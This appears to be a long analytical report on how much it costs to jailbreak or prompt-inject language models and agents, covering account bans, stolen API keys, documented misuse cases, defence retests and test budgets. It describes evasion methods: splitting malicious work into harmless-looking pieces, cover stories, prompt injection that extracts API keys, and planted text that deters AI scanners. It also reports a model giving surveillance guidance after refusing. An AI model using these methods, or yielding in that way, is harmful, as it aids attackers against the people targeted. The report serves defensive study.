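Hijacking GPT-5.5 costs about three times as much as hijacking Gemini if the comparison covers only successful attacks, and more than 50 times as much if it includes failures. The first figure leaves out most of GPT-5.5's resistance, because the attacks the model withstood don't count towards its average.

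An attacker who doesn't mind which action the agent takes could pay much less than $340 per success. Half of the successful attacks on GPT-5.5 needed no more than 29 calls. Someone who gave up on each example after 29 calls would spend at most about $120 on all 80 and succeed on about five, for roughly $25 each. Someone who needs one particular payment to go through can't move on to another example, and for most of the examples 800 calls weren't enough.

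Another benchmark, Adversarial Cost to Exploit, tests agents built on cheaper models. *ACE* (zachdotai, 2026), an announcement by one of the benchmark's developers, reports results for six budget models in identical agents. The most resistant model cost $10.21 to break, the next $1.15, and the other four less than $1 each. These prices suggest that a company using a budget model can raise an attacker's costs about tenfold by picking a resistant one, but most attackers could still afford $10.

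Whether an attack is worth spending $10 or $340 on depends on how many agents it reaches. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studied agents that trade shares after reading the news. It puts the cost of writing a false story with a language model at under one cent, and the attacker's possible profit at about $10 for each agent that reads it. At that rate, an attacker would recover the cost of a $340 search by reaching 34 agents. The $10 profit is an estimate, because the paper measured only the trades each story triggered, worth about $16,000 per agent. The one-cent cost applies only if the attacker can get the story into the agents' news feed.

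### Bans and account checks

API fees don't include the risk of losing the account. In the earlier example, a random search took 1,350 requests and cost $108 in fees. The table shows how much replacement accounts would add.

| Chance that a request leads to a ban | Accounts lost | Added cost at $20 per account | Added cost at $200 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.35 | $27 | $270 |
| 1% | 13.5 | $270 | $2,700 |
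| 10% | 135 | $2,700 | $27,000 |

The prices of $20 and $200 are only illustrations. An account is cheap if it needs only an email address and a prepaid balance. It costs more if the provider checks identity documents, because a banned attacker then needs another person's identity. Identity checks therefore make bans more effective, but they achieve little if the provider never bans anyone.

Bans make finding a jailbreak much harder, especially for a novice with only one usable identity. If each request carries a 1% risk of a ban, the novice has less than a one in 700,000 chance of sending the 1,350 requests needed for the search without being banned. At the rate that FAR.AI's red-teamer found jailbreaks for Grok, an expert would need about 150 requests to search in one domain, including confirmation, and would have about a 22% chance of finishing on one account. Someone who copies a published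 jailbreak may need only a few requests, so bans do little to prevent reuse.

How quickly a provider can spot a search depends partly on its filters. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all of FAR.AI's plain requests before they reached the model, so the provider could spot someone sending hundreds just by counting blocked requests. Grok's and Gemini's services blocked none of the plain cyber requests. The models refused nearly all of them, but the providers would have to search the conversations to find those refusals. Disguised requests probably trigger fewer blocks on any service.

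Account bans matter most for attacks that need huge numbers of cheap requests. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that automated search had defeated two deployed classifiers, using accounts exempt from bans. One attack took 660,000 queries costing $330, and the other took 800,000 queries costing $210.

A jailbreak also keeps working after a ban, from another account or for another person, until the developer fixes the weakness. Gleave and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete ways for outsiders to report jailbreaks. Even established testers get no guarantee that a developer will act on a report. A slower fix lets an attacker use the jailbreak more times without repeating the search that found it.

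An attacker who loses an account can also switch to another company's model. In the four domains where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok, one cost an estimated $102 to $206. In those domains, paying $14,000 for a jailbreak for Claude would make sense only if Claude could do something useful that Grok couldn't. In biology, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model, so switching to Grok might not help.

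Account bans offer much less protection against prompt injection. The attacker may need an account to develop the injection, but the final attack reaches the model through the victim's account. The victim pays for the request, and closing the account would punish the victim instead of the attacker.

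## What real attackers have been seen to do

The prices so far come from researchers who attacked models to measure them. People who attack a model for the result may choose other methods. In 2022, Giovanni Apruzzese and five colleagues published "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a collaboration between industry and academia on attacks against machine-learning systems. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team couldn't identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack.

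*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are a more practical way to attack network intrusion detectors than gradient-based attacks. Outsiders don't have the detector's weights, and its owners never meant outsiders to query it.

Language models differ on both points. Anyone can download an open model's weights, and hosted chatbots take queries from the public. Gradient-based and query-based attacks are therefore much more feasible against language models than they were against an intrusion detector, and the 2022 finding may not apply to them.

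Researchers can show that an attack is possible without showing that criminals use it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed documented "real-world" attacks on machine learning and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, so it was unclear who else would want to. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attacks on deployed classifiers have the same limitation as evidence.

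### Six documented cases

The most detailed public record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It doesn't give the attackers' budgets, so any estimate of what each attacker spent, or of which class they belong to, is partly a guess.

The attacker closest to a novice was a person in Gaibandha, a district of Bangladesh, who used Claude to write fake political news in Bengali for livestreams and rotated through 29 accounts to get around usage limits and detection. A homemade program generated at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions. That is perhaps one or two million tokens, which would cost $15 to $30 at the price quoted earlier for Kimi K3's output. Anthropic doesn't mention any refusals, so the operator may not have needed a jailbreak.

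A French-speaking hacktivist, also working alone, was far more skilled. In spring 2026, this person used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. For a month, the hacktivist ran the campaign on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid account, after finding them exposed in publicly available software. The keys' owners paid for the model, so the hacktivist may have spent almost nothing on it.

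An Iranian malware developer used free accounts across 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less well when the developer split the work into smaller tasks that each looked harmless. The developer's products included spyware and a fake login page for stealing passwords. Fitting the pieces together still took real programming skill.

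A Russian-speaking criminal operation had demanded $1.5 million to $2.5 million for data from an earlier victim, so it was probably not short of money. It used prompt injection to extract an AI vendor's API keys for several AI providers from the vendor's automatic evaluation system. The attackers began running their own work on those keys, then tried slight variations of the same approach on about thirty AI companies in four days. They tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed.

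A weapons cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but it got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work across sessions. The cell already had hardware and expertise. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. The rocket presumably cost the cell far more than using the model did.

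The most capable of the six was a Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt any that had been caught. Anthropic describes elaborate malware and infrastructure but does not mention an elaborate jailbreak.

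Anthropic's own investigations turned up the Bangladeshi operator and the Yemeni cell. It doesn't explain how it first noticed the other four.

These cases fit the four attacker classes badly, because AI agents let one person do work that used to take a team. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how well they organise AI systems to carry out an operation, rather than in technical skill. A threat model that limits a lone attacker to what one person can do by hand would not have covered the hacktivist.

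### Cover stories and second tries

The attackers in these cases mostly got past refusals by hand. They hid their purpose, split up the work or asked again. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user linked to China's local security services asked for a report on suppressing dissent. Claude refused, but after further prompting it gave usable guidance that named ten private citizens to target.

In November 2025, Google likewise reported that attackers were posing as students or researchers to get restricted information. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes state-linked groups that gave the model an expert's role and a false story about their work. According to the report, attackers in early 2026 had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" for getting past the core security of frontier models. The safeguards may have held against better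 attacks, or attackers may have had little reason to develop any while a cover story often worked.

Simple tricks also work against AI used for defence. A crime group planted text in its malware to deter AI security scanners, according to Calcalist's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it*.

Google observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways to exploit them. A large number of prompts therefore doesn't prove that someone is searching for a jailbreak.

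The clearest query-based search came from an AI lab. Anthropic accuses seven labs based in China of illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic says one lab tried to extract Claude's private reasoning, which its safeguards are meant to withhold, by sending over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. The vast majority failed, and the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. The method is the same as for a jailbreak, though this isn't one in the usual sense because the reasoning needn't be harmful.

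At 41 cents per request, the price implied by FAR.AI's bound for Claude, the trial's 12,000 requests would have cost about $4,900. A skilled individual could afford that, but an AI lab has much more use for the result. The largest campaign Anthropic has measured, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and peaked at nearly 3 million a day. At that peak rate, 12,000 requests would take about six minutes. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer can't spread the cost of a search over that many requests.

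When safeguards blocked them, some attackers switched models instead of looking for a better attack. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because Zhipu's staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards. A platform for life-science researchers in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve used more permissive models for the requests Claude would refuse. A researcher working on bird flu ended up using only Anthropic's weakest models, because filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the weakest models gave limited help, mostly with clerical work and study design, so the filters did reduce the help the researcher got.

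### Someone else's bill

The attackers in these reports seem to have put more effort into gaining access to models than into bypassing their refusals. Stealing access to language models is common enough to have a name, LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that it has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases.

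A stolen account charged $100,000 a day could reach FAR.AI's $14,200 bound for Claude and GPT in about three and a half hours. A high price per jailbreak therefore does little to deter an attacker using a stolen account with a high spending limit, although the victim is more likely to notice the bill if the search is expensive.

Attackers also resell stolen AI access. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, describes hackers who sold unlimited access for $60 while a victim received a bill for nearly $1 million. At that price, a reseller who had to pay the bill would need more than 16,000 customers to break even. Buyers don't need to know how to steal accounts, so even a novice can afford large amounts of usage.

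Sellers now search systematically for access. One French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and scan them for keys and passwords that developers had left inside. Techzine describes a campaign that looked for exposed AI systems, checked which ones worked and resold access to them. Researchers' decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. Because the targets were decoys, these figures measure attackers' interest rather than how much they stole.

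Demand for stolen AI accounts seems to be growing. Their average price on underground markets more than doubled in 2026, according to Google findings covered in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). Buyers would have little reason to pay more if ordinary accounts worked just as well for them.

Stolen access also weakens bans and identity checks. The provider sees a customer who has already passed any checks, and the attacker's requests are mixed in with the owner's. Criminals associated with the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks. If the provider cancels a key, the attacker can switch to another stolen one, as the hacktivist's software did automatically.

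Groups that create false accounts can also keep operating after bans. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. At the $20 per account assumed earlier, replacing 5,000 accounts would cost $100,000, which an organised group could afford but a skilled individual couldn't. The real cost was probably lower, since such networks often use stolen cards and disposable email addresses.

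### Ready-made jailbreaks and altered models

Some sellers offer access to models that already comply with harmful requests. Xanthorox was sold on illicit marketplaces as an independent model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial models, so its customers were in effect paying for someone else's jailbreak. The seller could have removed the refusals from an open model for a few dollars. Using commercial ones instead suggests that they were more capable or easier to run.

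Buyers can't easily check what they are getting. Another group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. Such fraud raises the real price of a ready-made jailbreak, especially for novices who can't tell one model from another.

There is less evidence that attackers use altered open models. People publish these models openly, and Hadley's test of terrorism requests included two, but the threat reports don't connect any of the cases above to one. They do mention open models in general. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* summarises Google findings about malware that calls a language model while it runs. Some of the malware families are linked to Russian and North Korean state groups, and one of the models used is Qwen2.5-Coder, which has open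 weights. An unaltered model may be enough for such malware, because a request for a few lines of code often looks innocent.

### Which attackers use which methods

The table combines these reports with the costs estimated in earlier sections. The first three methods target closed models, where a gradient-based attack normally requires a stand-in model.

| Attacker | Gradient-based attack | Query-based attack | Manual attack | Altered open weights |
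|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | **Out of reach:** the computation is cheap, but making a string work on a closed model takes skill | **Affordable, not observed:** published code exists, but a ban could end the search | **Affordable, not observed:** the Bangladeshi operator apparently needed no jailbreak | **Affordable, not observed:** other people's altered models are free to download |
| Skilled individual | **Affordable, not observed:** $10,000 buys over 1,600 runs at $6 each | **Affordable, not observed:** stolen keys can cover the fees | **Observed:** the Iranian malware developer | **Affordable, not observed:** costs a few dollars for smaller models |
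| Organised group | **Affordable, not observed:** changing models is easier | **Observed:** the AI lab's 12,000 requests | **Observed:** the Yemeni weapons cell | **Affordable, not observed:** Xanthorox used commercial models instead |
| State | **Affordable, not observed:** a state might even steal the closed model's weights | **Affordable, not observed:** APT45's prompts had another purpose | **Observed:** cover stories from state-linked groups | **Affordable, not observed:** reports mention open models but not altered ones |

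Only one of the 16 pairings is infeasible, and the reason is a lack of skill. The price of computation therefore explains very little about which methods attackers choose.

"Not observed" is especially weak evidence that novices aren't using an attack. People share jailbreaks on social media, but a post rarely shows who later uses the jailbreak or for what purpose. Threat reports also concentrate on operations large enough to investigate, so they are likely to miss a novice who asks one harmful question.

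### Attackers who leave no record

Anthropic chose its case studies because they were notable or novel, and says they aren't typical. Even a complete list of banned accounts would be a biased sample of attackers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four ways the company finds misuse: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. These are more likely to catch attackers who trigger a filter, repeat a recognisable pattern or attract attention elsewhere. For example, Anthropic found the platform for life-science researchers after a filter blocked one request. Anthropic also points out that openly malicious users tend to be less sophisticated, because better attackers hide their intent.

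Gradient-based attackers could be more common than their share of banned accounts, because someone who computes a string at home and sends it once is much less likely to be caught than someone who argues with the model for hours. Suppose that none of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned had used a gradient-based attack. By the rule of three, such attackers would then make up less than about 0.4% of those Anthropic catches. If they were one-fiftieth as likely to be caught as other attackers, they could make up as much as 15% of all attackers without appearing among the 832. Both the count of zero and the factor of fifty are assumptions, and the accounts aren't independent, since one person may have dozens.

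People who run models privately are even harder to count. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a national surveillance system that runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the design work but not the system. A Chinese military researcher ran a private model alongside Claude, and the Yemeni cell built simulation tools that work offline. Anthropic learned about all three because they also used Claude. If they had used only downloaded models, no AI provider would have had a record of them.

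Each company also sees only part of an operation that uses several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. Government bulletins don't necessarily add independent evidence. ThaiCERT's *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* (2026), for instance, repeats Google's findings.

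### Why nobody has reported a gradient-based attack

The simplest explanation is that attackers don't need gradients, as Apruzzese and colleagues' title suggests. A cover story costs nothing and often works. If it fails, the attacker can try another model or buy access to one that complies. Gradients aren't much use against an open model either, because removing its refusals once is easier than computing a new string for each request. (Fine-tuning a model does use gradients, but to change the model and not the prompt.)

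It is also possible that attackers use gradients and nobody notices, because the provider sees only the finished prompt. A readable prompt from an automated search could pass for a handwritten one, and gibberish wouldn't prove that its author had used gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could run a search much like GCG but pick candidate changes at random. The results might look similar in a provider's logs.

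For criminals, the first explanation seems much more likely. Their simple methods keep working, and they have switched models when one became difficult. Hidden attacks by states are harder to rule out, because states have the experts, can tolerate the failures and have good reason to use a valuable jailbreak sparingly. Still, the Russian espionage operation was skilled, and Anthropic doesn't report any such attack from it.

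Attackers could find gradient-based attacks more attractive if cover stories stop working and weaker models no longer meet their needs. These attacks are also becoming easier to develop, now that agents like those in *Claudini* can design new ones. Attackers already use agents for similar research on ordinary software. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month.

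## Whether defenders test with realistic budgets

Most attackers in the threat reports used methods that took little effort, but some also had stolen accounts and plenty of time. Anyone who tests a safeguard has to decide how much of that effort to imitate, because a test that uses too little will make a weak safeguard look strong.

### Twelve defences retested

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. They said such defences are usually tested with fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose attacks such as GCG that are not adjusted. For each defence, they instead chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it and tuned that attack.

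| Type of defence | Examples | Success rate of tuned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95%, above 95%, 98% |
| Training on example attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks for signs of an attack | Data Sentinel, MELON | above 80%, 95% |

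MetaSecAlign originally reported a success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it. Keeping MELON's design secret would therefore have protected about a fifth of the tasks.

These rates depend heavily on the model behind the defence. The next table compares two models on 80 AgentDojo tasks. The "fixed" columns give the success rate of a standard template. The "search" columns give the success rate of Nasr and colleagues' automated search, with the median number of target calls per successful search in brackets.

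| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% (13) | 0% | 75% (58) |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% (14) | 0% | 47% (74) |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% (21) | 0% | 75% (45) |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% (46) | 0% | 49% (82) |
| MELON | 0% | 89% (20) | 0% | 71% (110) |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, while the search succeeded on three-quarters of the tasks. A developer who ran only the template on this model would learn nothing about which defences help.

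The defences Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini to about half. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%, so some of its protection may come from blocking legitimate work. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search, with several runs in parallel, would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time.

The 12 defences aren't a fair sample of those available. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail on most of the chosen tasks. They note that such designs suit only some jobs and make agents noticeably less useful. A company whose agent does one of those jobs could still use such a design, which the main result doesn't cover.

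### A cheap attack by expensive people

The search could call the target up to 800 times per task. In the reinforcement learning attacks, the attacking model had 160 attempts per example, split into 32 sessions of five rounds. The contest offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges.

*SecPO*'s attacks on GPT-5.5 cost roughly 5 cents a call. At that price, the median successful search would cost between 65 cents and $5.50, depending on the model and defence, and a search that used all 800 calls would cost $40. Nasr and colleagues argue for assuming an attacker with ample computation, but even a novice with $1,000 could afford 25 full searches.

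The attacks' greatest demand was for expertise. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who wrote a separate scoring method for each defence they attacked with reinforcement learning. In those tests, the attacking model was a closed model without safety training, which outsiders can't normally get. In the attacks on filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score, which a commercial service has no reason to show its users.

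Conversely, a test can use a lot of computation and still be weak. A typical GCG run tests 256,000 candidates. Data Sentinel's designers found that it detected almost all GCG attacks and some simple adaptive ones, but Nasr and colleagues' tuned attack beat it in every case. Each GCG candidate takes much less computation than a full reply, so counts of the two aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that a developer with a fixed budget should spend more of it on adapting the attack.

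### Does a defence have to stop everyone?

Nasr and colleagues argue for testing defences against strong attackers, partly because of the history of image classifiers. Researchers published defence after defence, and others broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Tests against weak attackers had made the problem seem much easier than it was. Nasr and colleagues argue that a failed attack can't prove that a defence works, so testers should try as hard as possible to break it.

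Ehghaghi and colleagues argue in reply for work factor, because a defence that an expert can break may still stop a novice. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend filters as a useful but limited way to block unsophisticated attacks.

Their contest gives some evidence for this view. Participants' submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on succeeded 11.1% of the time without MELON and 0.4% of the time with it. If every attempt had the same chance, someone who made 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed without MELON but would have an 18% chance with it. An organised group that could make thousands of attempts would get through either way.

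Other contest results point in the opposite direction. MELON made no clear difference on GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, and attacks succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models. PromptGuard probably didn't make the models more vulnerable. The contest rewarded the shortest successful prompt, so participants had a reason to keep submitting variations of a prompt that already worked, which inflates the success rate. The same effect could have distorted the MELON figures.

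PIGuard more than tripled the median number of calls in a successful search on Gemini, but at 5 cents per call this raised the cost only from 65 cents to $2.30, which any attacker could pay. Its larger effect was that 29% of the searches now failed. A developer should therefore report both the number of attempts and the share of attacks that never succeed, and compare them with a particular attacker's resources.

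### What published tests measure

Commercial developers also use fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues cite the documentation for Meta's Prompt Guard filter and the model card for xAI's Grok 4 as examples. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes safeguards against the most serious risks as still "nascent" in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), so it's unsurprising that testing methods vary.

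The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index, according to Gleave and Barton-Cooper. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. By the institute's definition, a C+ means that the tests vary in validity, or in how hard testers tried to bring out dangerous behaviour, and that outsiders contributed little.

Some public benchmarks emphasize the result of a single attempt. Gray Swan's tracker ranks 54 models by the "chance of a break within one attempt", which was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon on biological weapons. This is a reasonable way to compare models and fits a casual user who asks once and gives up, but the ranking can be wrong for a persistent attacker. The benchmark would be much more useful if it also included the rates after 10 and 100 attempts.

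Artificial Analysis' index uses common jailbreak techniques, so it measures resistance to people who reuse known methods, as most attackers probably do. A high score wouldn't show how well a model resists someone who studies its filters.

OpenAI assumed a much stronger attacker before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the largest model to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber harm, because anyone who downloaded the weights could try the same. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk threshold in both areas.

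Few attackers can match OpenAI's skill at training models, so this is a rare case where the tester was probably more capable than nearly all the attackers it was meant to represent. The test also assumes that refusals are already gone, so it doesn't need to estimate how long they would last. However, the result holds only for a limited time, because people can still download gpt-oss and train it with methods and data that didn't exist in 2025.

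### Days instead of weeks

Independent testers often have too little time to test models thoroughly. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Several groups often share one connection that accepts a limited number of requests, so they quickly use them up.

For example, suppose five groups have five days to test and equally share a connection that accepts 60 requests a minute. Each could send about 86,000 requests. That is enough for a random search like FAR.AI's on Grok, which took at least 46,000, but far too few for the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, which used 660,000 queries and would take one group 38 days at that rate. A real attacker can start the longer attack on the day of release and let it run.

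Developers give testers this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". Chan blames this dependence for the short testing periods and limited access. The dependence may also discourage testers from publishing embarrassing results.

Realistic tests can also be expensive. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, was asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that each flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One such flaw would cost at least five times the whole budget of a skilled individual on RAND's scale.

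Researchers without an agreement have more time but less legal protection. Longpre and Appel (2025) point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that independent evaluation of AI lacks such protection. Many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or report them to only one developer when several have the same problem. Gleave and Barton-Cooper add that looking for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and that promises not to pursue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

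OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks that would help with weapons of mass destruction, but participants have to sign a broad non-disclosure agreement, and some capable people refuse. Anthropic lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 and publish them after coordination, but it doesn't pay for these reports. Both arrangements probably reduce the hours of skilled work that developers get from outsiders.

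### Where testers have the advantage

Testers have some advantages that attackers can only envy. The table compares several tests described above and in earlier sections.

| Test | Budget | Closest attacker | Testers' advantage | Testers' limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues' search | 800 calls per task | Expert who has studied the defence | Saw filters' confidence scores | One run per task |
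| Nasr and colleagues' contest | Over 500 people, $20,000 in prizes | Crowd of mixed skill | Watched the agent's reasoning and actions live | Didn't know which defence they faced |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | 1,500 combinations per model | Someone reusing public techniques | Ready-made toolkit | Couldn't adapt to refusals |
| Anthropic's public test | About 3,700 hours | Crowd of mixed skill | Automatic grading, filters that never changed | One week |
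| UK AI Security Institute's automated search | Up to 800,000 queries | Organised group | Accounts exempt from bans | Relied on one kind of attack |
| Gray Swan's tracker | One attempt in the headline figure | Casual user | Attacks sourced from its own contests | No retries in the headline figure |

If each request carried a 1% risk of a ban, an attack with 800,000 queries would use up about 8,000 accounts, which would cost $160,000 at $20 each. The institute was exempt from bans and paid $210 in fees. Its result shows that the filter has a weakness, but the $210 figure would greatly understate the attack's cost to someone on the ordinary service.

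Testers also fall short of attackers in ways unrelated to money. They work as one team, whereas the public includes many people with different ideas. Nasr and colleagues compared their own search with a group of human participants on 29 tasks. The search succeeded on 69% of them, the best single participant on 75%, and the participants as a group on all 29. The comparison exaggerates the difference in skill, because hundreds of people could try each task while the search ran only once, but real attackers have the same advantage of numbers.

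Attackers can also choose the weakest version of the service, including its lowest reasoning setting. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning settings and called this the conservative choice, since models that reason for longer are generally harder to jailbreak. That is conservative for showing that a model is easy to break, but a conservative test of whether a model is secure would use the lowest setting. FAR.AI screened Claude and GPT at a medium setting, so its failure to break them is weak evidence of how they behave with less reasoning.

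### A minimum standard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) presents FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, on the basis that it is easier to agree on what security is clearly too little than on how much is enough. Under the standard, a model should have "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no known or easily discovered version of a listed set of jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

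The standard accounts for compute by using attacks that somebody could find by automated means with little of it. It doesn't set a minimum amount of compute that an attack must require. The attacks are made from 67 building blocks, including 23 ways of presenting the harmful request and 17 ways of disguising it, such as encodings. Developers can meet the standard with defences that other companies have already described and deployed, so they can't easily object that it is impractical.

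FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its test because of their cost, but Timm and colleagues call an adaptive search "affordable for a handful of prompts". FAR.AI had to cover 1,500 combinations, five domains and several models, while an attacker may need only one answer from one model. An attacker can therefore have enough compute for an attack that a tester can't run at that scale.

Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, and later events support them. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote in August 2026 that researchers had since found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Failing the standard is much more informative, because it means that common techniques work on a model even though other companies have shown how to block them.

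Developers can also use the test to decide which domains to examine more closely. Across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of random and expert-chosen attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert succeeded more often, but largely where random attacks also worked best. A developer with little money could therefore run random attacks to find its model's weakest domains, then pay experts to test those.

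Developers need to repeat the test for every release. An expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Relying on the Grok 4.3 results would have overstated the newer model's vulnerability in biology and may have understated it in the other domains.

The standard's main weakness as policy is that it relies on words such as "reasonable" and "reliably". FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak makes "reliably" precise, but a regulator that adopted it would pass a model with a hundred jailbreaks that each worked on 70% of requests. The regulator would also need a second limit, perhaps on the share of requests that at least one listed jailbreak can unlock.

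### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

When testers find a jailbreak, developers also have to judge how serious it is. The US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow set of cyber tasks, according to Gleave and Barton-Cooper. Developers and officials had no agreed way to discuss how serious it was. Anthropic then published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

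The level comes from adding scores on four factors:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or task it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone with the recipe needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get the recipe.

The last two separate the difficulty of finding a jailbreak from the difficulty of using it, much as smartcard evaluators do. Anthropic defines them in terms of human effort, skill and access to the recipe, and doesn't mention money or computation. These definitions fit the evidence from real attackers, who rarely seem to run out of computation. They would be less suitable for an attack that is simple to run but needs 800,000 queries.

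A jailbreak that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder has kept secret, scores zero for discoverability. Once someone posts it online, it gets the full score, even though neither the model nor the jailbreak has changed, so developers can't treat a low score as permanent.

Because the factor scores are added together, a jailbreak that is hard to find can still rate as serious if it is powerful and broad. But if the score for capability gain is zero, the rating stays at level 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but today it would give an attacker no added capability because every scanner detects the flaw. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't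 lower it.

The Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November 2026. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three of Anthropic's factors. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS, the scores security teams use to rank software flaws.

A shared scale would make it harder for one company to dismiss a finding that another treats as an emergency. Developers would still have a conflict of interest when scoring their own models. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent organisation to do the scoring, or at least an outside expert to hear appeals. Developers also can't use a severity score to decide how long to keep looking for unreported jailbreaks.

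### Choosing a test budget

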